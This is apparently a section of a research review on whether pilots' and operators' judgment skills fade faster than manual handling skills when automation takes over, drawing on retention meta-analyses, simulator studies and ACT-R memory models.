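|---|---|---|
| Physical | 69 | −0.75 |
| Cognitive | 109 | −1.15 |
| Measured by speed | 33 | −0.32 |
| Measured by accuracy | 145 | −1.00 |
| Fixed sequence of steps | 58 | −0.71 |
| Continuous or open-ended | 120 | −1.04 |

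Arthur and colleagues counted a task as physical if it required strength, endurance or coordination, and as cognitive if it required perception, mental operations, problem solving or decisions. People lost 0.40 of a standard deviation more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. This figure is the most direct support in the retention research for the claim that thinking skills fade faster, and textbooks and training manuals could easily quote it as proof.

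This comparison doesn't settle whether thinking skills fade faster than handling skills, mainly because "physical" here does not mean hand-eye skill. Of the 69 physical results, 34 came from tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, and those tasks depend largely on remembering the procedure. The cognitive group is just as mixed, and anomaly detection or diagnosis may make up only a small part of it.

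Researchers also used speed as the measure more often for physical tasks (about 28% of results) than for cognitive ones (13%), and people lost far less when the measure was speed. On a rough calculation that ignores differences in sample size, this difference alone would produce a gap of about 0.1, or a quarter of the total. The breaks may also have differed in length, and Arthur and colleagues had too few results to compare physical and cognitive tasks over equal breaks.

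The last two rows of the table seem to contradict the 1971 experiment and the Boeing study, because here people kept fixed sequences better than continuous tasks. Arthur and colleagues had expected the reverse, based on studies that included a 1960 report by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer. Their explanation is that cognitive tasks, which supplied 85 of the 120 continuous or open-ended results, pulled the average down. They had put problem solving in the same category as tracking (keeping a pointer or an aircraft on a moving target) because neither has a definite beginning and end. So the row for continuous tasks doesn't show how well hand-eye skill lasts either.

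*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) covers a much larger collection of 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It treats the retention interval as continuous instead of sorting it into bands, so it can estimate a rate of loss. Without practice, accuracy fell by 0.08 of a standard deviation per month and speed fell by 0.06.

They estimate that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, about 13 months when measured by speed, and about 11 months when measured by a mix of the two. The time for speed is twice that for accuracy, although the monthly rates of loss differ by only a third. Part of the reason may be that people gained more speed than accuracy in training, so they had more to lose before reaching the halfway mark.

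Both meta-analyses therefore suggest that people become inaccurate before they become slow. This is a problem for audit, because counting finished reviews won't reveal that a reviewer is working at the old pace but missing more errors. The engineers in the Boeing study slowed down before they made mistakes, but they had the flow diagram to help them stay accurate.

Tatel and Ackerman cannot show whether judgment fades before handling, because they included only skills with a motor component. They use "procedural" in their title in a sense closer to physical skills such as riding a bicycle. Some of the tasks they included may well also require thought, and they note that a task's type and complexity may affect how fast skill is lost, but they do not compare motor skills with purely mental ones. The figure of 6.5 months may therefore be far too long or too short for somebody who checks an AI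 agent's plan.

### Handling fades too

The introduction to Ebbatson's doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), describes an Airbus A321 returning to Nottingham East Midlands airport in fairly calm weather. The crew flew the approach by hand with the flight director on, but forgot to select its approach mode, so it never prompted them to descend. When they noticed that the aircraft was slightly too high, they switched the flight director off and continued on raw data.

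They had enough distance left to recover from such a small error, but the pilot could not steady the aircraft. It kept straying from the approach path and lost too much speed, and its tail struck the runway on landing. The investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named the pilot's inadequate manual flying as a significant factor. The crew had at first missed what the automation was doing, but they caught that mistake in time and failed at the handling instead.

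In the thesis's main study, Ebbatson tested pilots of highly automated airliners on a demanding manual flying task. An examiner judged that a significant proportion of them flew poorly. Pilots who had done more hand-flying recently performed better, but the amount they had done over their careers made little difference. Recent practice affected how well they held their airspeed, which was also the 747 pilots' weak point in manual flying. Ebbatson and three colleagues published this work in the journal *Ergonomics* in 2010.

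Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of 126 airline pilots, *Flying the Needles*, also suggested that recent practice matters. Long-haul pilots flew worse manual approaches than short-haul pilots, and the type of flying they did predicted the quality of an approach better than any other factor. Haslbeck and Hoermann call this erosion, though they inferred the decline from a difference between groups.

Long-haul pilots' work is closer to the situation the claim describes than that of most people in the retention experiments, because they watch the automation for hours but make few landings. If hands-on skill lasted under those conditions, they should have kept it. Their results rule out the simplest version of the claim, in which automation erodes thinking skills and leaves handling skills intact. The results do not show that judgment lasts any longer, because Haslbeck and Hoermann did not test the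 same pilots on diagnosis or navigation.

It may not be possible to separate thinking skills cleanly from handling skills. Before testing anybody, Ebbatson interviewed expert pilots about the mental demands of hand-flying a large jet. They described relying on highly refined mental models, which let them predict the aircraft's behavior with very little effort. A pilot who moves the thrust levers a moment before the speed starts to fall is using prediction as well as hand-eye skill. If that pilot's speed control gets worse, either skill could be fading.

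### Idle people and people who watch

Most of the retention experiments measured what happens to people who stop doing a task altogether. The Boeing engineers went back to their desks for four months and did not monitor an automated spacecraft during that time. Even the private pilots, who kept flying for a while, had gone an average of five months without a flight by their last check.

The claim that judgment fades faster than handling is about people who keep working with the automated system. A pilot watching an autopilot gets no practice at moving the controls, but still sees the instruments, hears the radio and can follow the flight. That seems likely to protect judgment better than handling, so judgment would fade first only if watching were very poor practice for it. Volz's flight-planning study suggests that watching can be very poor practice, at least for calculation and estimation.

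The Boeing study hints at what makes watching worthwhile. Sitterley and Berge gave some of the engineers monthly refresher sessions without access to the controls. The engineers reread the flight manual, answered written questions and studied photographs of the instrument panel at successive moments of a flight. For each photograph, they predicted how the flight would continue, then checked the next one to see if they were right.

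After three months, these engineers steered as well as they had at the end of training. After six months, they still did on two of the four measures, and they made almost no errors in the emergency procedure, though they were slower than before. Their last session was just before the test, so some of the benefit may have come from a fresh reminder. But engineers who had only that session steered worse than those who had been predicting every month.

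An operator who keeps predicting what the machine will do next, and notices when the prediction is wrong, is doing much the same exercise, while one who only waits for an alarm is closer to the engineers who stayed away. If both worked the same shifts for years, they would appear equally practised in a study that recorded only their hours with the automation.

Expertise is the other large difference. Researchers can train novices to a standard in days or weeks, so novices dominate the experiments, and 88% of the results in Arthur and colleagues' 1998 meta-analysis came from laboratories. Earlier reviewers had considered extra practice after mastery one of the strongest protections against forgetting. The meta-analysis found only a weak effect, but just 30 of its results included any information about such practice. A captain with 17,000 hours has had far more of it than an engineer with 34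 simulated flights, and probably more in handling than in diagnosing rare faults. Loss rates measured in novices may therefore be too high for both of the captain's skills, and by different amounts.

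## Which fades first: reconstructing, predicting or noticing?

"Judgment" covers several abilities, and an average rate of loss could hide large differences between them. To find out which fades first, researchers have to test each one separately in the same experts. The most detailed attempt so far is a study that the aerospace company Honeywell ran for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reported in *Cognitive Skill Degradation: Phase III* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024).

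### Ten skills

The Honeywell team listed the thinking skills a pilot uses to keep an aircraft on its intended path at the right speed and height. An earlier phase of the project, with two expert pilots, had identified 19 skills. After consulting five more pilots, the team cut the list to ten and tested six of those skills. The third column of the table shows whether each skill is closest to state reconstruction, prediction, anomaly detection or diagnosis.

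| Skill | What it means | Nearest match | Apparent effect of time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Seeking out information from instruments, charts and memory | State reconstruction | More susceptible |
| Integration | Putting several pieces of information together | State reconstruction | More susceptible |
| Estimation | Working out a value without measuring it | State reconstruction, partly prediction | More susceptible |
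| Prediction | Projecting future events from incomplete information | Prediction | Less susceptible |
| Planning | Choosing a strategy and a set of actions | Prediction | Less susceptible |
| Communication | Knowing when and how to share information | None | Less susceptible |
| Assessment | Judging how much a piece of information matters | State reconstruction | Not tested |
| Interpretation | Drawing conclusions from what one sees and hears | State reconstruction, diagnosis | Not tested |
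| Mental construction | Building a mental picture of the situation | State reconstruction | Not tested |
| Comparison | Checking pieces of information against each other, including spotting changes | Anomaly detection, diagnosis | Not tested |

The results were partly the opposite of what Lubold and colleagues had expected. They thought estimation, prediction and planning might fade more because these skills take deliberate thought, and that collection and integration might last because experienced pilots do them almost automatically.

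Estimation is hard to classify. It helps a pilot work out the aircraft's present state, but the team also counted judging when the aircraft would reach the next waypoint as estimation, which most people would call prediction. So the finding that prediction held up depends partly on how the team separated the two.

### From Phoenix to Los Angeles

All 24 pilots had airline experience in the Airbus A320 or the Boeing 737. Eight were current, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. Half of each group flew the A320 and half flew the 737.

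Each pilot flew one simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, which the team divided into seven scenarios. The pilot reviewed the paperwork, prepared the flight deck, took off, climbed against a time limit, entered a holding pattern, descended under a speed restriction and landed. No equipment failed. A qualified pilot working for the researchers sat in the other seat.

After each scenario, an experimenter asked what the pilot had looked at, expected and planned. Two researchers and a pilot then reviewed the recordings and marked each sign of the six skills, agreeing about 89% of the time. Five months later, 11 of the pilots who had been away from airline flying, and still had not returned to it, repeated the flight with small changes.

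### Knowing what to look for but not where

Pilots who had been away longest often remembered what information they wanted, but not where to find it in the flight management computer. They flipped through its pages, muttering things like "where is…". Pilots who had flown more recently checked the loaded route on their own before going through it with the other pilot, but six of the eight who had been away longest tended to skip this check. In the 737, pilots who had been away took about nine minutes longer on average to brief and set up the flight deck. The A320 groups showed no statistically significant difference.

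The pilots had lost more of the knowledge they needed to supervise the automation than of the knowledge they needed to fly without it. They forgot how the flight management computer, autopilot, autothrottle and flight director work together, and what each mode does. They mostly remembered basic flight controls and engines, the standard profile of a flight, and the terrain around Phoenix.

The A320 pilots who had been away longest nevertheless turned on the autopilot earliest after takeoff, at an average of 1,675 feet, compared with 2,475 feet for current pilots. They said they felt less confident and wanted a stable aircraft. The heights varied a lot between pilots, and the 737 pilots showed almost no such difference, but the A320 result suggests that pilots who are unsure of their flying may rely on the systems they remember least well.

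There is less evidence on estimation. Two of the pilots who had been away longest could not fully recall their usual rules of thumb for fuel, so they used cautious ones instead. During the climb, the controller asked the pilots to climb from 28,000 to 32,000 feet within two minutes, which required a rate of 2,000 feet per minute. Pilots who had been away for 12 to 24 months took five to eight seconds longer to act.

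Five months later, the controller asked for a climb of 5,000 feet in three minutes, or about 1,667 feet per minute. Four pilots who had accepted the first request refused this one and said they did not want to do the math. Of the five who accepted, three got the rate wrong. Lubold and colleagues treat this as support for a decline in estimation, though they acknowledge that the second calculation, 5,000 divided by three, was harder than the first, 4,000 divided by two. The wrong answers may therefore have nothing to do with the extra five months.

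### A takeoff without the flight director

The departure from Phoenix is a good example of a failure of integration in flight. Before takeoff, the pilot should switch on the flight director. The main display shows the automation's active modes, which a pilot can combine with the speed, height and pitch (how far the nose points up or down) to tell what the aircraft is doing and why.

Three of the eight pilots who had been away longest forgot to switch the flight director on. One noticed within seconds of leaving the ground and corrected it. The other two took 10 to 15 seconds to realise what was wrong, then couldn't remember where the switch was and asked the other pilot for help.

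One of the A320 pilots read his speed, height and pitch and noticed that the aircraft was slowing down when it should not have been, but he could not explain why. To do so, he would have had to connect the falling speed with the mode indications and remember how the modes affect one another. He disengaged the automation and flew by hand.

This incident fits the claim well, because the pilot's handling skill got him out of a situation he could not work out. But integrating information was only part of the problem. He also forgot the switch, which was a lapse in procedure recall, and he had lost knowledge of the modes. Lubold and colleagues point out that lost knowledge can stop a person from using a skill. This pilot might have integrated the information easily if he had remembered what each piece meant.

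A 737 pilot who had been away for 6 to 12 months wondered why his aircraft would not accelerate past 220 knots. He looked at the departure chart, found a speed limit, and realised that he had left it out of his briefing and had not set his display to show such limits. Like the A320 pilot, he noticed something odd about the speed, but he knew where to look for the explanation.

### Was prediction sturdy, or already weak?

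During the descent into Los Angeles, the controller told the pilots to slow to 250 knots. That put the aircraft at risk of being too high for the altitude limits ahead, so the pilots had to use the speed brakes, panels that add drag. Most of the A320 pilots anticipated this and extended the brakes at once. But not all the pilots anticipated that they would need the brakes again later in the descent.

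Eleven of the 24 pilots extended the brakes before the computer displayed a message calling for more drag. The other 13 waited for the message. Pilots who acted early were spread across all three groups, and all 24 met the altitude limits. In the holding pattern, some pilots planned much more thoroughly than others, but thoroughness had no clear link with time away either.

A year or two without flying therefore seems to harm prediction less than the claim would suggest. Yet more than half the pilots waited for an alert from the machine about a problem they could have foreseen. Current airline pilots spend much of their time supervising automation. If that weakens the habit of thinking ahead, theirs would already have weakened before the study began, and comparing them with pilots who had stopped flying would not reveal the loss.

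In the retest, four pilots got distracted by other tasks during the descent and had to take extra measures to stay on the path, which they had not needed to do the first time. All four still met the limits. It's hard to tell whether they had become worse at predicting or were too busy to do it.

### Half the pilots entered the wrong hold

Twelve of the 24 pilots programmed the holding pattern incorrectly: three of the eight current pilots, six of the eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months, and three of the eight who had been away for longer. The flight management computer filled in a course that did not match the published one, so the pilots had to correct it from the chart and check the leg lengths and turn direction. Most of the A320 pilots who made a mistake had the wrong course, and one current 737 pilot entered left turns instead of right.

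The pilots who had been away longest did as well as the current ones, so these numbers do not look like steady decay. With only eight pilots in a group, the three extra errors in the middle group could easily be chance. Six of the pilots who returned five months later had made a mistake the first time. Four of them now got it right, but they remembered the earlier test.

All the pilots appeared to check the pattern by looking at it on the map display. A typical remark to the other pilot was "That looks right to me. That look right to you?" But half of them had not properly compared the entry with the chart. Three discovered their mistake only when the experimenter asked how they had checked the pattern. Similarly, the 747 pilots often noticed a failed instrument but did not always cross-check it.

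The hold was also the study's closest test of whether pilots notice errors. Elsewhere, the evidence is mixed. Three pilots entered the wrong top altitude during preparation, but all caught the error by the next scenario. On the retest, three pilots set the flaps wrong and caught the error before takeoff. But another returning pilot flew through the localizer, the radio beam that marks the runway's line, and realised it only when the controller called.

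Checklists and briefings may have helped with the altitude and the flaps by making pilots look at the settings again. The pilots had less reason to recheck the hold after entering it. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers did not set out to test noticing and planted no instrument failures. The study cannot show whether anomaly detection fades before or after state reconstruction or prediction.

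### What pilots said and what they could do

The researchers ranked the six skills mainly by interpreting particular events and answers. Counting how often pilots mentioned or showed each skill in the interviews produces a different ranking. The table gives the average count per pilot.

| Skill | A320, current | A320, away 12–24 months | 737, current | 737, away 12–24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
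| Collection | 165 | 176 | 119 | 97 |
| Integration | 47 | 65 | 38 | 52 |
| Estimation | 58 | 54 | 49 | 44 |
| Prediction | 65 | 59 | 40 | 32 |
| Planning | 59 | 54 | 41 | 38 |
| Communication | 33 | 42 | 30 | 41 |

Pilots who had been away longest talked more about integration than current pilots did, even though integration was one of the skills that seemed to fade. Their counts for prediction fell slightly more than those for estimation, the opposite of what the study concluded.

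More talk doesn't necessarily mean more skill. Lubold and colleagues suggest that current pilots do some of this thinking so automatically they say little about it, while pilots who have been away have to work through it. That is plausible, but it means a count of pilots' comments could go up or down as a skill fades. The simulator incidents are better evidence, but there were few of them. People can also misjudge their own performance, so a pilot's confident explanation after the flight may not match what they did.

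The groups differed in more than time away. Current pilots averaged about 53 years old, while the other two groups averaged about 63 and 65. Older pilots might search an unfamiliar set of screens more slowly without having lost any skill. But the pilots who had been away also had over 8,000 more flight hours on average, which may have protected their skills. The team itself calculated that the statistical comparisons needed 32 pilots.

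The retest avoids the age problem by comparing each pilot's two flights. But no pilots in regular practice were retested, so nobody knows how much their performance would have varied between flights.

### When a computer does the sums

Volz's flight-planning experiment is closer than the Honeywell study to the situation of people who keep working with automation. She and Michael Dorneich published it in 2020 as *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*.

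Students with no experience of flight planning learned to calculate headings, ground speeds, distances and fuel with an E6-B, a circular slide rule made for pilots. They trained until each got every question right on a practice test. The students then took five tests, two weeks apart. All used the slide rule on the first and last. On the middle three, one group kept using it, one used a computer version, and one alternated between the two. Of the 59 students who started, 46 finished.

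| Method between the first and last tests | Students | First test | Last test | Drop in points | Size of the drop (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 18 | 70% | 50% | 20 | 1.08 |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% | 36 | 1.23 |
| Computer | 16 | 77% | 37% | 40 | 1.69 |

The computer group lost twice as much as the slide-rule group. The difference between their losses was fairly large (*d* = 0.79) but only just statistically significant (p = .045). On a six-question test, that difference is about one more wrong answer per student. Only the computer group found the work more demanding at the end than at the start. The results for speed are unclear because the slide-rule group slows down in one passage of the article and speeds up in another.

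Even regular practice did not keep the slide-rule group at its starting level. Nearly all its loss came between the first and second tests, and its scores then stayed roughly steady. Volz and Dorneich suggest that the students may not have learned the method well enough at the start, and nobody told them afterwards which answers they had got wrong. Their losses may therefore be a poor guide to how much skill an airline captain would lose.

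Scores fell more when the slide-rule tests were further apart. The gap between tests was two weeks in the first group, four in the alternating group and eight in the computer group. But every group did some flight planning every two weeks, so the experiment cannot show whether using the computer was better or worse than doing nothing.

Before the experiment, Volz and Dorneich interviewed six pilots, who thought calculation and estimation were especially likely to fade. The pilots were happy to let a computer do exact calculations but wanted to keep the ability to estimate answers themselves. A pilot with a rough figure in mind can notice when the computer's answer looks wrong, perhaps because somebody typed in the wrong distance.

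Noticing that an answer looks wrong is anomaly detection, which is close to what an auditor does. The students in Volz and Dorneich's study instead had to produce precise answers, and some may have failed because they forgot how to set the slide rule, which is a problem of procedure recall. Volz and Dorneich suggest that poor estimation may have kept the students from catching their own mistakes, but they did not test estimation separately. A more direct test of noticing would be to give people a computer that is occasionally wrong and count how many of its errors they catch.

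## Why would judgment fade while handling survives?

Volz and Dorneich's students lost more skill when a computer did their calculations, but the test scores can't show why. Judgment could be more fragile than handling because of the way memory works, because errors of judgment go unnoticed for longer, because automation takes away more of the practice in it, or because the system keeps changing. Several of these could be true at once. The two skills may also be equally fragile, with pilots getting more practice at handling.

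### Facts fade, habits last

*An Integrated Theory For Improved Skill Acquisition And Retention* (Kim, Ritter and Koubek, 2013) builds a theory of forgetting on the older idea that people learn a skill in three stages. *Learning and Retention* (Ritter, Baxter and colleagues, 2010) describes the same stages with examples from driving.

A beginner learns facts about the task and has to work out each action from them. Experienced drivers do this too when they try to get a car out of a deep rut. With practice, people turn the facts into "if this happens, do that" rules, which they follow deliberately, as when changing lanes. In the last stage, they follow the rules with little conscious thought, as experienced drivers do when keeping to a lane.

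Forgetting affects people differently at each stage of learning. Facts fade without use, and a beginner who loses one may be unable to do the task at all. Someone in the middle stage who forgets facts makes mistakes and misses steps. In the last stage, people can lose many of the facts and still perform well, because the rules are, in Ritter and colleagues' words, "basically immune to decay".

A pilot's handling belongs mostly to the last stage of learning. The order of a checklist and the meaning of each autopilot mode are still facts that pilots have to recall, at least if they rarely use them. Even an expert has to work like a beginner when facing an unfamiliar fault, because no rule covers it. Ritter and colleagues give the example of pilots in an emergency that their checklist handbook doesn't cover. These pilots have to reason from knowledge of the aircraft that they may not have used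 for years.

This account fits the Boeing engineers, who forgot the emergency procedure before their steering skills faded. It also fits the Honeywell pilots who remembered what information they wanted but not which page of the flight management computer held it.

### How much would a pilot forget in six months?

ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking developed mainly by the psychologist John Anderson, puts numbers on the fading of facts. It gives each fact an *activation*, which measures how available the fact is in memory:

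*B* = ln(sum of *t*^−*d*)

Here *t* is the time since one use of the fact, *d* sets how fast the effect of that use fades, and the sum runs over every use. "ln" is the natural logarithm.

If a pilot has used a fact only once and *d* has its usual value of 0.5, then one day after that use *B* = ln(1) = 0. After 180 days, *B* = ln(180^−0.5), or about −2.6. On this model, most of that drop, about 1.7, comes in the first 30 days.

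Whitehill (2013), in *Understanding ACT-R*, a tutorial on the model, gives the formula that turns activation into the probability of remembering. Leaving out the help that a person gets from cues in the situation, it is:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*B* − *τ*)/*s*))

The threshold, *τ*, is the activation at which a person remembers the fact half the time. The noise, *s*, sets how sharply the chance of remembering changes around that point. The table uses illustrative values of −1 for the threshold and 0.5 for the noise.

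| Uses of the fact | Activation | Chance of remembering it |
|---|---|---|
| One, a day ago | 0 | 88% |
| One, 30 days ago | −1.7 | 20% |
| One, 180 days ago | −2.6 | 4% |
| 13, all about 180 days ago | 0.0 | 87% |
| 100, all about 180 days ago | 2.0 | Over 99% |

The drop of 2.6 doesn't depend on these settings, but the percentages do. With noise of 1 instead of 0.5, the chances after a single use would be 73% a day later and 17% after 180 days. The threshold also has to match the unit of time, because counting in seconds instead of days lowers every activation by 5.7.

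Remembering also gets slower. In one version of ACT-R, a drop of 2.6 in a fact's activation makes retrieving it take about 13 times as long, not counting a fixed delay. A person could therefore still know what to do but take too long to recall it.

Real people forget much less than the table implies. Pavlik and Anderson, in *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*, taught 40 people the English meanings of Japanese words. In a second session, those who came back after one day averaged 64% correct, and those who came back after seven days averaged 52%. To fit these results, Pavlik and Anderson had to slow the model's clock between sessions, so that a day away counted as about 45 minutes.

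Slowing the clock in the same way for the pilot shrinks both gaps by the same factor, so the drop in activation stays at 2.6. But both activations are higher, so with the table's threshold and noise, the chances rise to over 99% after a day and 57% after 180 days.

A model of a more realistic task needed a similar correction. *Predicting Learning and Retention of a Complex Task Using a Cognitive Architecture* (Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter, 2021) compared an ACT-R model with 30 people doing a spreadsheet job with 14 subtasks. The people did the job once a day for four days, then again after a break of 6, 12 or 18 days. They got faster with daily practice and kept much of what they had learned through the break. When the model's clock ran at normal speed between sessions, the model forgot so much overnight that its time rose from 1,300 seconds on the first day to about 2,200 on the second. It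 fitted the human results best when its clock ran 25 times slower between sessions.

So the equation is useful for the general shape of forgetting, but nobody should use it to work out when a pilot needs retraining.

### What the memory account leaves out

ACT-R assumes that practised rules never fade, but Whitehill's tutorial shows that in the 1993 version, rules lost strength over time by the same kind of formula as facts. Long-haul pilots' poor manual approaches also suggest that handling can fade, unless their handling was never fully automatic.

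*Predicting Learning and Retention of a Complex Task*, a companion paper on the spreadsheet model, concluded that the middle stage of learning, which mixes facts and rules, begins on the first attempt and never completely ends. If that is true of people, even a very practised skill depends on some facts that can fade.

The theory separates what people have to recall from what they do automatically. This is also different from separating judgment from handling, because experts do a lot of their judging automatically. The Honeywell study is weak evidence against the theory, because two of the more automatic skills, collection and integration, were among those that seemed to fade.

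"Forgotten" may also be too strong a word. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that the model never deletes a fact, but can't retrieve one whose activation is very low. In the full version of ACT-R, a related cue raises a fact's activation, so a pilot who can't recall a rule may remember it when looking at the right chart. Someone who can't recall what they need for a diagnosis may therefore do better with the records in front of them than a recall test would suggest.

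### Mistakes that nobody notices

A pilot who banks too steeply sees the horizon tilt and can correct the bank within a second or two, but one who believes the aircraft is three miles further along than it is may see nothing wrong. If the computer is navigating, the aircraft will still turn at the right place, and the pilot may land without discovering the mistake.

Feedback matters a great deal in the best-known account of how experts acquire good intuition, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein. The two had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often professional judgment fails, while Klein had studied how well fire commanders and other experts decide under pressure. They agreed on two conditions for acquiring good intuition.

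To develop expert judgment, people need valid cues, meaning observable signs that have a stable relationship with what happens next. They also need long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a similar consensus among researchers since the 1990s, that decision-making expertise emerges only under particular conditions.

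Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but they had seen many sick infants, and a later blood test could show whether a suspicion was right.

A cockpit has plenty of valid cues, since speed, thrust and pitch follow the laws of physics. But automation weakens the feedback. The computer keeps the aircraft on its route whether or not the pilot understands where it is, so being wrong about its position has no consequences until the computer fails.

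People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease and his predictions came true. An operator who ignores an odd reading and then sees the machine correct the problem may likewise learn that odd readings don't matter.

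This account explains differences *within* judgment better than the memory theory does. A pilot who predicts that the aircraft will reach 10,000 feet before the next waypoint learns in a few minutes whether the prediction was right, but one who has misunderstood an autopilot mode may fly for years without discovering the mistake. Prediction should therefore hold up better than state reconstruction, which is roughly what the Honeywell team found. Kahneman and Klein also think professionals are normally expert in some parts of their job and not in others. Financial auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

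But Kahneman and Klein describe how people gain expertise, not how they lose it. A captain who learned to navigate by beacon 20 years ago had good feedback at the time. That skill would fade now only if the patterns the captain learned weakened or drifted without feedback to correct them.

Feedback also helps people only when they are performing the skill. A captain who never flies by hand has no control errors to correct. In the study of newly licensed private pilots, some of the worst declines were in steep turns and turns about a point, even though a pilot can see an error in those maneuvers almost immediately. Quick feedback may still help a rusty pilot recover the skill.

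### The practice that automation leaves

Automation takes away some kinds of practice more than others. Most of the 747 pilots sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, so they still practiced moving the controls and feeling the aircraft respond.

A map display leaves the pilot much less to do. It shows the aircraft's position directly, so the pilot no longer has to choose beacons, read the bearings and picture where the lines cross. Similarly, when an alert names the failed system, the pilot doesn't have to work out which one failed.

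Looking at the answer may be poor practice because, according to ACT-R, a fact gains activation when a person uses it. Someone who reads a position off a map is using what they know about maps, so even ten thousand hours of this would do little for their knowledge of beacons.

Experience can also reduce practice at checking. Ritter and colleagues note that people doing routine work stop checking whether each step worked, because they usually no longer need to. A pilot who has programmed a thousand holding patterns correctly has little reason to compare the next one carefully with the chart, and so rarely practises the comparison.

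Pilots can still do state reconstruction by estimating their position before looking at the map, just as the Boeing engineers made a prediction before looking at the next photograph. But the map makes this mental work unnecessary, and few people seem likely to keep doing it for years unless somebody asks them to.

This explanation depends on how designers have divided the work between people and machines, not on anything special about judgment. By the same reasoning, manual skill would fade first in a plant where computers move the valves but staff still trace every fault themselves.

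### When normal changes

Some knowledge can become useless even if nobody forgets it, because software, airline procedures and industrial plants change all the time. Balancing a bicycle, by contrast, works the same way after ten years.

Anomaly detection is especially vulnerable. According to Kahneman and Klein, experts recognise an anomaly by judging how typical or familiar a situation is, so they need an up-to-date sense of what is typical. Suppose an engineer learned years ago that a nightly data transfer takes ten minutes, but the company has since moved to faster servers that normally finish it in two. A ten-minute transfer is now a sign of trouble, but it looks fine to the engineer, who remembers the old figure perfectly.

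This isn't strictly skill decay, because the engineer would show no loss if tested on the old system. Retention experiments usually don't detect this problem because they retest people on the task they trained on. The Boeing engineers, for example, returned to the same simulated spacecraft. Such experiments may therefore understate how quickly judgment becomes unreliable in people who supervise a system that changes every month.

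People who supervise automation particularly need current knowledge. Kahneman and Klein argue that humans should keep supervising algorithms partly to catch changes in the environment that might make the algorithms obsolete. Someone who no longer follows the environment closely is less likely to notice those changes.

Hands-on skill has to adapt to change too. Ritter and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers changed a text editor's keyboard commands on the second day. The users felt much slower for an hour or two. They were slower than at the end of the first day but still faster than when they had started, and they had recovered by the end of the second day. These users were typing continually and could see at once when a command was wrong, whereas an engineer relying on an outdated idea of normal might not be corrected for months.

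This is the least tested of the four explanations. None of the pilot studies varied how much the aircraft or its procedures changed while the pilots were out of practice.

### Or is it only practice?

The simplest explanation is that judgment and handling fade at the same rate, but experts have practised handling far more. Psychologists call practice beyond mastery *overlearning*. On this view, an airline pilot has overlearned controlling the aircraft but has barely learned to diagnose a false heading.

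ACT-R's equation describes memory for facts, but it shows how much repetition could matter. In the table, 13 uses half a year ago leave a fact about as easy to recall as one use yesterday, and after 100 uses the six-month gap hardly matters. A pilot who hand-flies for five minutes and makes a correction every two seconds makes 150 corrections, but might diagnose only one faulty instrument in a whole simulator session.

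That comparison overstates handling's advantage, because repetitions close together count for less. In Pavlik and Anderson's experiment, people remembered words better in the second session if they had spaced out their practice in the first. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) points out that the plain equation does not capture this *spacing effect*. Pavlik and Anderson's version does, by making the effect of a repetition fade faster if the memory was already highly active when it occurred. So 150 corrections in five minutes count for much less than 150 spread over a year, but probably still more than one diagnosis.

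Some evidence also suggests that people learn diagnosis slowly because they get few chances to practise it. Ritter and colleagues describe Sherlock, a computer tutor that lets trainees practise diagnosing faults without doing the physical work between steps. Trainees learned as much in about 25 hours as others did in four years on the job, where a single diagnostic sequence could include steps that took hours. This evidence is about learning rather than forgetting, but it suggests that diagnosis improves when people get enough practice.

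The Boeing study is hard to reconcile with the practice explanation if practice is measured in repetitions. The engineers practised the emergency procedure more than five times as often as the flight, yet their skill at the procedure faded first. But they spent more time practising the flight, which added up to nearly four hours of steering, while the procedure was just a short series of button presses.

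The same problem makes the explanations hard to separate. A pilot practices handling many times an hour because control errors show quickly and need quick correction. Faults are rare, and finding the cause of one can take a long time. The difference in how much practice each skill gets would then result from a difference between the tasks themselves.

Unequal practice seems the best explanation for the gap among the 747 pilots, because it accounts for most of it without assuming that judgment is naturally fragile. The memory theory explains the Boeing result better, but it is about remembering steps, which is different from judgment.

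### An experiment to separate them

In a fair test, researchers would teach the same people both skills from scratch. The skills could be holding a simulated aircraft on its path by hand, and using raw readings to work out its position and find faulty instruments. The researchers would then have to make three things equal.

To match initial mastery, researchers could have everyone practise both tasks until they got 90% of the trials right on each. That would not be enough on its own, because two people with the same score may have learned a task to different depths. *In the Mind's Eye* (National Research Council, 1991) calls performance at the end of training a "highly imperfect index" of what people will retain. Researchers could also train some people just to the standard and others well beyond it, and record how many attempts and minutes of practice each person had.

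A test of disuse should keep participants from practising either skill during the break. Different people should return after one, three and six months, because taking a test is also practice. Tehranchi and colleagues complain that many studies have mixed up training and testing in this way. Everyday life could also bias the comparison, since driving might keep steering skills fresh while nothing in daily life resembles locating an aircraft by radio bearings.

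Both tasks need to be scored with the same kind of measure, such as the share of trials completed correctly within a time limit. Otherwise researchers would again be comparing seconds with feet, as in the Boeing study. The tasks should also be about equally hard.

If practice is all that matters, judgment and handling should fade together when people have practiced both equally. If judgment is inherently more fragile, it should fall further at every level of training. If the three-stage theory is right, the gap should shrink as extra practice turns facts into rules. To test the role of feedback, researchers could tell half the trainees immediately whether each position estimate was right and tell the other half only at the end of the session. Another group could spend the break watching an autopilot do both jobs, which is closer to what pilots do.

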